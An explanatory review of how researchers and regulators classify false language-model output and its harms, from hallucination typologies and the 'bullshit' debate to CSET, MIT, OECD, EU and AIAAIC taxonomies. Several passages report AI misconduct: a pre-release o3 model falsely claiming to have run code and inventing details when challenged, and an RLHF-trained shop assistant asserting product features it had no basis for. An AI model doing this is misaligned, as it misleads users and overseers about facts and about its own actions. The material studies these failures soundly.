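Kim and colleagues then re-tested 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations. Seven of the detectors rely on signs of uncertainty and score each response from 0 to 1. With the answer-only instructions, their average score was 0.61 for expressed uncertainty, 0.54 for confabulations and 0.43 for semantic illusions. Kim and colleagues call the high score for expressed uncertainty a failure because their scheme does not class it as hallucination. A hallucination detector should indeed not flag a model for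 saying it doesn't know. But the detectors saw only the original prompt, and a question can be labelled "expressed uncertainty" because of what the model said under another condition. Some of the flagged answers may well have been confident and wrong, and the detectors would have been right to flag those.

The results for correction are more convincing. The uncertainty-based methods corrected 29.5% of the semantic illusions they detected, compared with 3.9% of the confabulations. Only methods that supplied outside knowledge did much better on confabulations, correcting about 20%. The result could be circular, because confabulations are by definition the errors that survive rewording. Kim and colleagues reply that the methods never saw the paraphrases, and that the gap also appears for methods that do not use rewording. This rules out strict circularity, but questions that a model gets wrong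 under every condition are likely to be the hardest, and difficulty alone could produce much of the gap.

### Knowledge and certainty as separate axes

*HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) also asks whether the model has the knowledge, but treats certainty as a second, independent question. This gives four kinds of hallucination, a word the paper uses for any factually wrong answer.

| | High certainty | Low certainty |
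|---|---|---|
| **The model has the knowledge** | Certainty misalignment | Hesitation |
| **The model lacks the knowledge** | Uninformed guess | Informed hedging |

To test for knowledge, they collected six answers to each question from each of three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They concluded that a model had the knowledge if all six answers were correct and lacked it if none were. They set aside the 3% to 5% of questions for which only some answers were correct. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, each model answered about two thirds of the questions correctly all six times.

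They then used different prompts to repeat the questions that each model "knew". Depending on the model, prompt and question set, 4% to 14% of the answers were now wrong. Llama had named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but named the Arctic fox when instructed to be truthful and accurate. The instruction may not have caused the error, because the new prompt also contained one worked example instead of three.

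Simhi and colleagues checked their sorting by steering, which adds a fixed adjustment to a model's internal activations to push it towards correct answers. Steering supplies no new facts, so it should help only if the model already has the knowledge. It corrected 13% to 21% of errors on questions the model "knew" and 5% to 7% of errors on the others. The difference supports the distinction, but steering should have corrected almost none of the errors in the second group, so six failures evidently do not prove that the model lacks the knowledge.

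Simhi and colleagues set a much higher standard for knowledge than Kim and colleagues, who need only one correct answer under any condition. If a model answers a question correctly in 15% of attempts, Kim and colleagues would count the knowledge as accessible as soon as one attempt succeeds. In the six-answer test, the same model would get all six answers wrong about 38% of the time, and Simhi and colleagues would then say that it lacks the knowledge. Nearly all the other cases would fall into the middle group that they set aside.

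Definitions of certainty also differ. Kim and colleagues judge certainty by wording, so "30 June" without any qualification is confident. Simhi and colleagues use a score for the model's certainty, such as the probability it assigns to its answer. If the chatbot writes "30 June" without qualification but gives that date a probability only slightly higher than other dates, the answer is confident by its wording, which is all Marta can see, but hesitant by its score.

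The knowledge axis resembles an older distinction, which Simhi and colleagues credit to Evans and colleagues (2021). An output is untruthful if it is false, whatever the model "believes", and dishonest if it does not match what the model "believes". Suppose the correct date is 31 May, but a chatbot trained on an outdated page internally represents 30 June as correct. Answering 30 June would be untruthful but honest, while answering 31 May would be dishonest but, by luck, truthful.

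Simhi and colleagues call errors that a model makes despite knowing the right answer "dishonest" hallucinations. The term is too strong if dishonesty implies anything like lying, since people sometimes call a neighbour by the wrong name even when they know the right one. Showing that a model lied would require evidence that it represented the answer as false when it gave it, not just that it can answer correctly on other occasions.

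### The argument that the output is bullshit

Some philosophers think that calling a language model's false output a "mistake" or a "lie" implies that the model cares more about truth than it does. They prefer "bullshit", in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense. In a passage quoted in Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*, Frankfurt explains that bullshit "need not be false". Unlike a liar, who misrepresents the facts or his own beliefs, a bullshitter misrepresents what he is up to.

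Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater applied the idea to ChatGPT in 2024. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Bullshit is speech or text whose producer is indifferent to whether it is true.
2. Developers design language models to produce text that reads as if a person had written it, and not to convey truths.
3. A model either has intentions or has none. If it has none, it has no intention to convey truths. If it has some, they follow its design, which aims at being convincing.
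4. Either way the model is indifferent to truth. Unlike a rock or a dictionary, it also produces new sentences that look like statements of fact.
5. Its output is therefore bullshit, even when it is true.

They call this "soft" bullshit. "Hard" bullshit also requires an intention to mislead the audience about what the speaker is doing. They think ChatGPT may produce hard bullshit too, because its function is to seem like an ordinary conversation partner, but they admit that this depends on controversial views about minds.

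In *ChatGPT is not bullshit*, Routledge (2025) objects to the definition in step 1 and to the claim of indifference in step 4. Frankfurt's bullshitter has an ulterior motive, and without that requirement the concept would also cover an actor rehearsing lines, who is indifferent to their truth. Routledge argues that chatbots have no such motive and are not, in effect, indifferent to truth, because likely words are often true ones. For example, the most probable word after "Shakespeare wrote Romeo and" also completes a true sentence. Similarly, a compass helps people find geographic north even though it tracks only the Earth's magnetic field.

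Fisher (2024) argues in *Large language models and their big bullshit potential* that whether a model bullshits depends on how it is built. Fisher counts a model as bullshitting if it answers a factual question without first assessing the answer for truth, which models can do but suitable guardrails can prevent.

Fisher's version is more useful for classification. If everything a model writes is bullshit, the label applies to the right date as much as the wrong one, and nobody can use it to sort good output from bad. Fisher's version also lets researchers investigate the question model by model.

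*The Polite Liar* (2025) makes the claim about design more specific by tracing the indifference to truth to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a stage of training that adjusts a model towards answers people prefer. It argues that people reward fluency, helpfulness and tone, none of which measures whether an answer is true. This is too strong as a general statement, since some raters check facts and prefer correct answers. But it suggests an experiment comparing a model before and after RLHF.

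*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in a simulated shop. An assistant helped a customer who could see only the prices of three products. The researchers varied what the assistant knew about whether the cheapest product had the feature the customer wanted. The table shows how often one model, Llama-3-8b, claimed that it did.

| Assistant's information | Claimed the feature before RLHF | Claimed the feature after RLHF |
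|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The model's estimated beliefs changed much less than its claims, so the training seems to have made it less committed to reporting the truth rather than more confused about it. Before RLHF, the model's claims followed its information fairly closely, which is evidence against the idea that indifference comes with the basic design. The experiment used small, older models and rewarded immediate customer satisfaction, so it shows that RLHF can have this effect, not that it always does.

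Liang and colleagues also propose a "Bullshit Index". For each statement in a set, they use a multiple-choice question to measure the probability p that the model assigns to the statement being true. They also record whether the model asserts the statement (y = 1) or denies it (y = 0). The index is 1 − |r|, where r is the correlation between p and y.

Suppose a model gives four statements probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1. If it asserts the first two and denies the others, r is about 0.99 and the index is about 0.01. If it does the reverse, r is about −0.99 and the index is still about 0.01. Liang and colleagues interpret the positive correlation as sincerity and the negative one as lying. If the model asserts the first and last statements and denies the middle two, r is 0 and the index is 1, which they interpret as indifference. The index stays low for an honest mistake, in which the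 model asserts something false that it represents as true.

The index can miss lies because few liars reverse everything they believe. A dishonest salesman may say that every product has the feature when he knows that some lack it. His claims never vary, so the correlation cannot be computed. If he occasionally admits that a product lacks the feature, he may score as partly indifferent to the truth, although he knows which of his claims are false. A high index is therefore compatible with selective lying, and since it summarises many statements, it cannot classify a single one.

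Liang and colleagues also label four forms of bullshit in the text itself: empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering, which means misleading people with true statements. An assistant palters, for example, if it praises a fund's strong past returns but leaves out its high risks. Such an answer would pass a fact-check of every claim. People struggle to identify these forms consistently. In the human studies, Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was only 0.03 to 0.18.

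### What it would take to call an output a lie

In the traditional philosophical account, a lie is a statement that the speaker believes to be false and makes to get someone else to believe it. To show that a model lied, an investigator needs evidence beyond the words themselves that the model represented the statement as false at the time and made it because of its effect on the listener.

One case shows how hard this is. In *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model* (Chowdhury, Johnson and colleagues, 2025), the non-profit research lab Transluce tested an early version of OpenAI's o3 model. The model had no tool for running code, but it repeatedly told users that it had run Python programs to get its answers. In one conversation, it claimed to have done a calculation on a 2021 MacBook Pro outside ChatGPT. When users challenged such claims, it often invented more details to defend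 them.

These statements were false and fabricated, because the runs and the laptop did not exist. It is less clear whether they were lies. Transluce's researchers point out that the model could not see its own reasoning from earlier turns of the conversation. When a user asked how it had reached an answer, it had no record of that reasoning and may have given a plausible story instead, which would be confabulation in something close to the clinical sense. Training that rewarded convincing answers could also have produced the claims, which would make them closer to bullshit.

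Several further findings would strengthen the case for a lie:

- In the same conversation, the model correctly answers a neutral question about whether it can run code.
- Its reasoning, written just before the claim, notes that it has no such tool and plans to say otherwise.
- Measurements of its internal activations indicate that it represents the claim as false while making it.
- It makes the claim more often when the user cannot check it or would be pleased by it.

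The first finding would show only that the model has the knowledge, as in the tests by Simhi and colleagues. The second would be strong evidence, but its absence would prove little, since Young found in experiments with planted hints that models often leave decisive factors out of their stated reasoning. The fourth would be evidence of the model's purpose, and the shop experiment provides some, because the assistant made many more false claims after training for customer satisfaction, even when it had information that the feature was missing.

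Without such evidence, "false report of an action" is the safer label for the o3 case. Anyone with the transcript and a list of the model's tools can verify it, and it already covers the danger that a user may rely on a calculation that never took place.

### The dispute over the word "hallucination"

"Hallucination" had a favourable meaning when it entered the field. Maleki, Padmanabhan and Dutta (2024), in *AI Hallucinations*, trace an early use to computer vision in 2000, where "hallucinating" extra pixels made a blurred image sharper. Researchers later used the term for objects that image systems wrongly detected, and then for fluent but unsupported text.

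Maleki and colleagues searched 14 databases for work published up to October 2023 and found 333 records with a definition of "AI hallucination". They found no agreed meaning, even within one field. Definitions in machine translation included "fluent but irrelevant", "fluent but inadequate" and "abnormal and unrelated".

They also report two objections from psychiatry to the word "hallucination". It means a perception without a stimulus, but language models do not perceive anything, and their errors come from data and prompts. The word may also add to the stigma of mental illness, especially schizophrenia. Hicks, Humphries and Slater make the more practical objection that people who think a model misperceives the world will try to fix it by giving it better inputs, which has had limited success. Later evidence weakens this objection more than the others, because Kim and colleagues found that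 supplying outside knowledge was the only approach that corrected a meaningful share of confabulations.

The alternatives also have problems. Maleki and colleagues note that "confabulation" and "delusion" are medical terms too, and prefer "fabrication", "stochastic parroting" and "hasty generalization". "Confabulation" is also ambiguous: NIST uses it for false output in general, while Kim and colleagues use it only for errors that persist through every rewording. Routledge objects to "bullshit" as a blanket moral judgement and suggests names for specific faults, such as "botsplaining" for confident explanations without a basis.

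Researchers have not settled on a replacement for "hallucination". Kim and colleagues cite a survey in which 40.46% of researchers preferred "fabrication", the largest share they mention. Kim and colleagues keep "hallucination" as the general term because "confabulation" describes only one of their two types of error. "Fabrication" is similarly limited, since it suits the invented Councillor Ferri and his press release much better than a deadline that is a month off.

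## The criteria that separate one type of harm from another

Two taxonomies can put the same false, harmful output in different categories because they sort harms by different criteria. In an invented example, Ruth, a warehouse worker with back pain, asks a chatbot how much paracetamol she can take. It answers, "Adults can safely take eight grams of paracetamol a day." The usual maximum for adults is four grams, and larger amounts can damage the liver. The chatbot gives the same answer in every case below, but the category changes with who reads it, what they do and why the chatbot produced it.

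### Which interest the output damages

If Ruth follows the advice and injures her liver, the harm is to her health. If she misses two weeks of work, she also loses money. If thousands of people read the sentence and repeat it, the public knows less about a common medicine than it did before.

Shelby, Rismani and colleagues (2022), in *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems*, reviewed 172 articles and frameworks and grouped the harms they found into five themes:

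- **Representational harms** reinforce unjust beliefs about social groups, for example through stereotypes.
- **Allocative harms** deprive disadvantaged groups of opportunities, information or money.
- **Quality-of-service harms** arise when a system works worse for some groups than for others.
- **Interpersonal harms** include loss of control, technology-facilitated violence, loss of privacy, and diminished health and well-being.
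- **Societal harms** affect shared systems such as knowledge, culture, politics, the economy and the environment.

Informational harm belongs to the last theme. It covers misinformation, which may or may not be deliberate; disinformation, which is deliberately false; and "malinformation", which is true but shared to hurt someone.

This scheme classifies Ruth's liver injury as an interpersonal harm, even though nobody else is involved, because it lists health under that theme. Her lost wages are harder to classify. "Economic loss" is a type of allocative harm, but allocative harms involve unequal treatment of groups, and Ruth didn't lose money because of her group. If the chatbot gave the right dose in English and the wrong one in Swahili, the error would be a quality-of-service harm to Swahili speakers.

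Whether the sentence is also an informational harm depends on how widely it spreads. Shelby and colleagues define misinformation by its spread, and describe societal harms as often indirect and not necessarily the result of a single incident. A wrong answer hardly fits that description if only Ruth receives it, but does if 100,000 people receive it.

### Who bears the damage

Harms can also be classified by who suffers them, which a list of harmed interests doesn't record. *Not My Voice!* (Hutiri, Papakyriakopoulos and Xiang, 2024) studied 35 incidents involving synthetic speech and found that the type of harm depended on how the victim had come into contact with the system. It distinguishes people who are the subject of a system, interact with it, suffer because of it without necessarily using it, or are excluded from it.

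The first three can all apply to the paracetamol sentence:

- Ruth interacts with the chatbot and takes the dose herself.
- Her father suffers because of it if she gives him the tablets, even if he has never used a chatbot.
- A real doctor becomes its subject if the chatbot attributes the sentence to her, and the damage is then to her reputation.

The fourth doesn't fit, because a person whom the chatbot excludes never receives the sentence.

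The same person can be both a victim and responsible for the harm. In one group of incidents, callers used synthetic voices to report invented threats and send armed police to innocent people. The officers were deceived, but they also carried out the raids. A nurse who believed the chatbot and gave a patient eight grams would be in a similar position. A taxonomy with separate fields for the victim and the person responsible needs to allow one person to appear in both.

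### Tangible or intangible, actual or potential

CSET built its AI Harm Framework partly on a year of labelling about 100 incidents in the AI Incident Database. It requires four elements:

1. There is an entity, such as a person, group, company or place.
2. The entity experiences a harm event, in which harm definitely occurred, or a harm issue, in which it did not occur but reasonably could have.
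3. The harm has a direct link to the behaviour of an AI system, so that it would not have occurred if the system had been absent or had behaved differently.
4. The system counts as AI under a definition that each user of the framework has to supply.

The third element excludes some accidents that involve AI. A driverless metro train crashed into a wall in Delhi in 2017 because staff had failed to deploy its brakes after a maintenance check, so CSET does not count the crash as an AI harm. The third element would also exclude Ruth's injury if she had already decided to take eight grams and would have ignored any other answer. But the AI need not be the only cause, so her decision to swallow the tablets does not by itself exclude the injury.

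Harm is tangible if a third party can observe it as it happens, verify it afterwards and judge with certainty whether it occurred. Ruth's liver damage shows up in a blood test and her lost wages on a payslip, so both are tangible. Intangible harm cannot be observed directly, even if its effects can. In CSET's example, a child watches a violent video. An onlooker may see the child cry, but the crying is an effect of the harm, which could occur without it.

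CSET separates tangible from intangible harm because people agree more readily about the tangible kind. Its annotators disagreed more often about whether an intangible harm had occurred. In one case, a Scottish football club's automatic camera kept following a referee's bald head instead of the ball. Some people would call this an inconvenience, while others might say the fans or the referee suffered emotional distress.

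CSET classifies each harm as tangible or intangible, but one incident can include several harms of both kinds. It lists misinformation under "detrimental content", a type of intangible harm. In the version of its taxonomy for the AI Incident Database, the paracetamol sentence therefore needs two labels, only one of which depends on what Ruth does.

| What happens | Tangible harm | Intangible harm |
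|---|---|---|
| Ruth takes the dose and injures her liver | Harm event | Detrimental content |
| She is about to take it when a pharmacist who lives next door happens to call and stops her | Near miss | Detrimental content |
| She doubts the sentence and takes nothing | Harm issue, since someone else could believe it | Detrimental content |

The last column never changes because this version does not separate intangible events from intangible issues. CSET explains that the line between them is unclear and that news reports often lack the detail needed to draw it. A false statement that nobody acted on can therefore appear as an intangible harm, without any record of whether it hurt anyone.

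The database version also sets a lower standard for identifying the victims of intangible harm. Tangible harm requires a specific person or thing that someone could potentially identify, but for intangible harm it is enough to describe a group, such as everyone who asked the chatbot about paracetamol that week. If the sentence was only in a developer's test log and nobody had read it, even such a group would be hard to name. CSET might still treat the fault as a harm issue, since its examples include weaknesses that developers find in testing.

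CSET chose to track misinformation partly because its occurrence is relatively easy to assess, even though the harm is intangible. The content is easy to check, since anyone can look up the maximum dose, but nobody has measured the damage to readers' beliefs in the third row of the table. In practice, people who apply the label identify a kind of output and assume the harm.

### Human or AI, on purpose or not, before or after release

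All the criteria so far look at the damage. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Risk Repository*, also sort risks by cause. Their repository, based at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), contains 1,725 risks from 74 earlier taxonomies and frameworks. One of its two classification systems covers domains, including misinformation. The other, the causal taxonomy, has three parts:

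- **Entity:** a human or an AI system causes the risk through a decision or action.
- **Intent:** the risk is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal (intentional) or an unexpected one (unintentional).
- **Timing:** the risk occurs before or after deployment, which means use by end users and not just developers.

Each part also has an "other" option for mixed or unclear cases. The table shows how the explanation for the paracetamol sentence changes its classification, although Ruth reads the same words each time.

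| Why the chatbot gave the wrong dose | Entity | Intent | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| It predicted the wrong number | AI | Unintentional | Post-deployment |
| Its developers trained it on a leaflet with a misprint | Human | Unintentional | Pre-deployment |
| A shop owner told it to recommend large doses so that he could sell more tablets | Human | Intentional | Post-deployment |
| Ruth's question was ambiguous and it misunderstood her | Other | Unintentional | Post-deployment |

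The second row is debatable. The developers made their mistake before release, but Ruth got the answer afterwards, and Slattery and colleagues classify risks that span both periods as "other".

Of the risks with enough information to classify, 42% were caused by an AI system and 38% by a human. Intentional and unintentional risks each made up 35%. The most common combination was a human acting intentionally after deployment (18%), followed by an AI system acting unintentionally after deployment (14%). These figures are shares of the risks that writers of risk lists have described, and they don't measure how often those risks occur.

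"Unintentional" is hard to apply to a model because someone has to decide whose goal and whose expectation matter. If the developers' expectations count, the wrong dose was unexpected, because they wanted correct answers. But suppose their tests had shown that one in a thousand answers about doses was wrong, and they released the chatbot anyway. They could not have predicted Ruth's answer, but they would have expected some users to get wrong ones. A literal reading of the definition would make this risk intentional even though nobody wanted it, because the definition does not separate what people aim for from what they only foresee.

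Another possibility is to judge intent by the model's own goal and expectation. The wrong dose would then be intentional only if the model had a goal and expected the false answer to result from pursuing it. Showing this would take much the same evidence as showing that the model lied. Without that evidence, the error would probably be labeled "unintentional" whether the model lacked the right figure, failed to retrieve it or was indifferent to the truth.

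Slattery and colleagues did not have to choose between these readings because they classified each risk as the source document presented it and tried not to infer intent. In their database, "unintentional" means that the source document described the outcome as unplanned, and is not a finding about the state of any model. Hutiri and colleagues avoid the difficulty by considering only the intent of the people and companies that create or deploy a system. That seems a better choice for incident records, because evidence about a company's plans is usually easier to find than evidence about a model's.

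### How severe the damage is

Severity is often missing from taxonomies. CSET left it to a later version of its framework, and CSET's version for the AI Incident Database counts even scraped skin as a tangible harm. The MIT repository does not record severity either. The OECD recommends that definitions of harm cover severity, scale, reversibility and the potential to recur.

In the EU AI Act, severity decides whether an event falls under the legal definition at all. The Act defines a "serious incident", and the Commission published draft guidance on the term in September 2025. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), the guidance counts these as serious harm to health:

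- a life-threatening illness;
- a temporary or permanent impairment of a body structure or function;
- a condition that requires or prolongs a stay in hospital;
- medical intervention to prevent any of these.

If Ruth feels sick for an afternoon, CSET would record a tangible harm, but the EU threshold would probably exclude it. If doctors give her an antidote in time to prevent liver damage, the case qualifies as serious harm because they had to intervene, even if she recovers fully.

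### Two official lists without an entry for false output

The OECD's definition of an "AI incident" and the EU's definition of a "serious incident" both require an AI system to lead, directly or indirectly, to one of four listed harms. Sidhu and colleagues quote both lists, which differ mainly in how high they set the threshold.

| | OECD: AI incident | EU: serious incident |
|---|---|---|
| **Health** | "injury or harm to the health of a person or groups of people" | "the death of a person, or serious harm to a person's health" |
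| **Infrastructure** | Disruption of critical infrastructure | Disruption that is both "serious and irreversible" |
| **Rights** | Violations of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights | Infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights |
| **Other harm** | "harm to property, communities or the environment" | "serious harm to property or the environment" |

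Neither list mentions false output. The paracetamol sentence counts as an incident only if it leads to one of the listed consequences, most obviously harm to health. If Ruth reads it and takes nothing, it is at most a hazard under the OECD's definitions, and the EU definition does not cover it.

The word "communities" might bring damage to public knowledge within the OECD list. Suppose the sentence circulates in a town's parents' group until many members believe it and stop trusting the local pharmacist, who gives the correct dose. The town has lost a shared source of reliable advice, even if nobody has taken too many tablets yet. The OECD also accepts that some harms are intangible and that harm can affect whole societies. On this reading, the loss of trust is itself a harm to a community.

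This reading could erase the line between incidents and hazards. If every widespread false belief harmed a community, a popular false statement would be an incident as soon as people believed it, and the OECD would have little use for the hazard category for such statements. A sensible compromise is to require evidence of damage to a particular community, such as the parents' loss of trust, and not just a count of readers. The wording permits this but doesn't require it. Ruth's private conversation would not qualify under either reading.

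Damage to public knowledge can be an incident under the OECD definition but mostly falls outside the EU's. The EU list leaves out "communities", so this damage would have to count as an infringement of fundamental-rights obligations, and a wrong dose in a model's output would rarely be one.

The EU's test of causation is broad once a listed harm has occurred. The European Commission's *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025), a copy of the draft guidance, sets the test as whether the harm "in its concrete form" would have occurred without the incident or malfunction. Indirect causes also count. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* gives the example of an AI system whose incorrect medical analysis does harm only after a clinician acts on it. A nurse's decision to trust the paracetamol sentence would therefore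 not rule out causation.

It is less clear whether a single false sentence is an "incident or malfunction", but it could probably count as one, because the Commission's examples include misclassifications and unexpected behaviour as well as significant drops in accuracy. The doubt arises because the draft guidance describes an incident as an unplanned deviation in a system's performance, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025). A chatbot that has always got one dose in a thousand wrong is arguably performing as usual.

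The type of system matters too. According to the law firm Freshfields, the draft guidance covers only high-risk AI systems, while providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk have a separate duty to report. Ruth's chatbot might therefore fall outside the guidance even if she died. Under the Act's 2024 text, as reproduced by the data-protection consultancy DATUREX, makers of high-risk AI covered by the EU's medical-device rules have to report only fundamental-rights incidents under the AI Act, and device law has its own rules for reporting injuries. A patient's death from a wrong dose given by a medical device could therefore be missing from the AI Act's serious incidents, so a count of those incidents will not include all serious harm from AI.

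California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced models, counts some deception as a "critical safety incident" even if no harm follows. As Sidhu and colleagues explain, the model must use deceptive techniques against its own developer to get around controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and must show a materially increased risk of catastrophe. The paracetamol sentence would not count, since the chatbot misled a customer and not its developer.

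### Whether categories must exclude one another

Categories are mutually exclusive if each case fits only one of them. Suppose a database holds ten incidents in which a chatbot gave the paracetamol sentence. Four readers injured their livers, and one of them also lost wages. A fifth lost wages but was not injured, and the other five came to no harm. The total for each category depends on the labelling rule.

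| Rule | Misinformation | Injury | Financial loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One label, for the most serious consequence | 5 | 4 | 1 | 10 |
| One label, for the first problem in the chain | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Every label that applies | 10 | 4 | 2 | 16 |

With one label per incident, the categories add up to the number of incidents, which makes it easy to calculate shares and compare years. But a reader of the first row would think that only half the incidents involved misinformation, and a reader of the second would not learn that anyone was hurt. The third row keeps all this information, but its total of 16 is not the number of incidents, and an annotator who adds labels more freely will make the problem look larger.

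Shelby and colleagues accept that their categories overlap and have grey areas, and they encourage users to consider several harms together. They found more than one type of harm in about 80% of the articles they reviewed. Some of their terms also overlap by definition. If the shop owner deliberately spreads the paracetamol sentence, it is both disinformation and misinformation, because they define misinformation without regard to intent.

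Slattery and colleagues use both approaches. Their causal categories are mutually exclusive, but only because cases that do not fit are labelled "other". That label covers 20% of the classified risks for entity, 30% for intent and 25% for timing. It includes both risks that a human and an AI system cause together and risks with no stated cause. The domains can overlap in principle, but coders put each risk in the single most relevant one. AI-generated disinformation, for example, concerns both misinformation and malicious use but is counted under only one.

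Sidhu and colleagues leave open whether incident categories can be both exclusive and complete without being too coarse to be informative. Much of the difficulty comes from giving a whole incident one label. A database can instead give each harm its own entry, with one value for each criterion. Ruth's liver injury would be tangible, actual and severe, her lost wages would have a separate entry, and both would link to the same false sentence. Analysts could then count sentences, injuries or people without mixing them up. However, annotators would have more work, because they would have to make several judgements about each harm from news reports that often do not contain the answers.

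## When false output is itself counted as a harm

The AIAAIC taxonomy lets annotators list as many harms as they find in one incident, so they can record both Ruth's liver injury and her lost wages. Of its 69 specific harms, only "information degradation" has a definition that mentions hallucinatory content. A chatbot's false answer can therefore be listed as a harm in its own right, alongside injury and financial loss, if it meets the rest of that definition.

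### How volunteers built the taxonomy

The volunteers who answered AIAAIC's open call started work in June 2023, each in a personal capacity. Abercrombie and colleagues report that the group met at least once every two weeks and took no money from large technology companies. It made decisions by rough consensus, a practice from internet engineering in which a group can go ahead despite objections once it has properly considered them.

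The group first asked about 50 users of the AIAAIC repository what they needed from it. It then used existing taxonomies, research on AI risks, and human-rights documents such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights to write the first draft. Outside experts commented on the draft, including on misinformation, and the group revised definitions after test rounds in which annotators disagreed. The repository supplied more than 1,500 incidents and issues, based on an estimated 10,000 or more news, legal and research reports.

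| Harm type | Number of specific harms | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 4 | Identity theft |
| Physical | 4 | Bodily injury |
| Psychological | 11 | Addiction |
| Reputational | 2 | Defamation |
| Financial and business | 7 | Loss of earnings |
| Human rights and civil liberties | 11 | Loss of privacy |
| Societal and cultural | 15 | Information degradation |
| Political and economic | 7 | Electoral interference |
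| Environmental | 8 | Excessive water consumption |

The group worked from public reports, so its list reflects the harms that journalists, courts and researchers notice. This is a particular limitation for false output, because people don't report wrong answers they haven't recognised as wrong.

Annotators mark each harm as actual if the public sources explicitly state that it has occurred, or as potential if they suggest that it is reasonably likely to occur. If a newspaper reports that Ruth went to hospital with liver damage, her bodily injury is actual. If the article adds that the chatbot is still giving other people the same dosage advice, an annotator could also record a potential bodily injury to those people.

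The "potential" label fits poorly with AIAAIC's own definition of harm. *Risks vs. Harms* (Pownall and Kanayama, 2025), written by AIAAIC's founder Charlie Pownall and a contributor, defines harms as damage or loss that has already occurred, so a potential harm is a risk. It also criticizes the International AI Safety Report, prepared for the 2025 summit in Paris, for describing the AIAAIC taxonomy as a list of hazards. The mistake is understandable, since annotators can mark any entry in the taxonomy as potential.

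The group intends to keep revising the list, which Li and colleagues later reused for their own. In November 2024 Abercrombie and colleagues corrected typos and references in their paper and added a printable diagram. The name of the entry on information also varies. *AI Harmonics*, which analyses annotations from March and April 2024, calls it "Information ecosystem degradation". The longer name is better because it makes clear that the harm is to a society's supply of information, not to one answer.

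### What "information degradation" requires

The definition has four parts:

1. Someone or something creates or spreads information.
2. The information is "false, hallucinatory, low-quality, misleading, or inaccurate".
3. It degrades the information ecosystem.
4. It causes people to form false perceptions, decisions or beliefs, or to lose trust in accurate information.

The first two parts describe the output and the last two its effects. Read literally, the definition requires all four. The sentence about eight grams of paracetamol meets the first two as soon as the chatbot writes it. It meets the third only if it damages something larger than Ruth's own knowledge, and the fourth when she believes it, if one person counts as "people".

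Microsoft's guidance for designers, *Types of AI harm*, lists inaccuracy itself as a harm and calls it "one of the most common and consequential harm types". It lists incomplete output as another type. Pownall and Kanayama criticise a different Microsoft taxonomy for classing "inadequate fail-safes" as a harm, and they would presumably object here too, because an inaccurate answer is a fault that may not hurt anyone. The wording of the AIAAIC entry avoids this objection, but annotators may be tempted to apply the label to anything false, as with CSET's label for misinformation.

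The definition does not separate unfaithful output from untrue output. Suppose a document wrongly dates Google's founding to 2001. A summary that repeats the error is untrue and one that silently corrects it is unfaithful, but both could receive the same label. Fixing the first requires correcting the document, while fixing the second requires making the model follow it. The term "low-quality" widens the entry further, because many repetitive articles can be low in quality and still be true.

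Information degradation belongs to the societal and cultural type, which covers damage to the functioning of societies, communities and economies. Abercrombie and colleagues explain that similar harms can appear under two types if they are distinct. For example, "personal health deterioration" concerns an individual and "damage to public health" concerns groups. Information degradation has no matching entry for an individual who believes something false. The nearest is "autonomy/agency loss", which means losing the ability to make informed decisions or pursue goals. This fits Marta's case only loosely, because she made one uninformed decision about her rebate but could still ring the town hall.

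### Where else a false output can land

Many other entries can apply to a false output because of its subject or consequences. The examples in this table are invented.

| Entry | What the definition requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Defamation | A false perception of a person, group or organisation | A chatbot says a local builder has a conviction for fraud |
| Loss of confidence or trust | An unfair change in how others see someone, which costs them relationships, capital or recruits | The builder's bank reads this and refuses him a loan |
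| Over-reliance | "Unfettered and/or obsessive belief" in a system's accuracy or other qualities | A user stops checking anything the chatbot tells her |
| Historical revisionism | A reinterpretation of an established historical account | A chatbot tells pupils that a well-documented famine never happened |
| Electoral interference | False or misleading information that can mislead voters or undermine trust in elections | A chatbot gives the wrong polling day |
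| Personal health deterioration | A physical decline over time | A patient follows a wrong diet for two years |

The definitions are inconsistent about whether information must be false and whether it must have an effect. "Historical revisionism" doesn't mention falsehood, so a chatbot's accurate report of a new archival discovery would count. "Electoral interference" requires only that the information can mislead voters, so a wrong polling day seems to count as soon as the chatbot writes it. A wrong paracetamol dose, however, counts as information degradation only if it damages the information ecosystem. Elections may warrant stricter treatment because a vote is hard to repeat, but Abercrombie and colleagues do not argue this.

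Trust also has different meanings in different entries. The reputational entry is about other people's trust in the victim. "Institutional trust loss", under political and economic harm, is about trust in public institutions, and information degradation includes lost trust in accurate information. If a chatbot's errors lead people to distrust chatbots, none of the three obviously applies, and this distrust might even be a good result.

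The definition of "Loss of right to information" concerns the right to seek, receive and share information that public bodies hold, so a false answer alone does not fit it. Marta's deadline was information of this kind, but the chatbot did not restrict her right to it because the town's leaflet was still available. The entry would fit better if the town had taken down its website, closed its telephone line and left residents with only the chatbot.

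The AIAAIC list has an advantage over many others because it includes reputational harm. Abercrombie and colleagues compared it with eight other taxonomies and found reputational harm in only three of them. The comparison used AIAAIC's own nine harm types as its criteria, so AIAAIC was certain to cover them all, but the omission in other taxonomies still matters for invented claims about real people.

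### Whether the misled user is a "third party"

The project's annotations show that the "third-parties" in the AIAAIC definition of harm include users. *AI Harmonics* reports that annotators could choose among nine groups of affected people, including "Users", meaning people "harmed when using or consciously interacting with a technology system". They recorded users as the harmed group 39 times under human rights and civil liberties, 29 times under autonomy and 14 times under physical harm.

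The other groups, which include investors in the company that developed or deployed the system and workers who manage its data, make "third party" harder to interpret. The term must therefore mean roughly anyone other than the organisation responsible for the system. It would be simpler for the definition to say so, since "third party" usually means someone outside a transaction, and a user is inside it.

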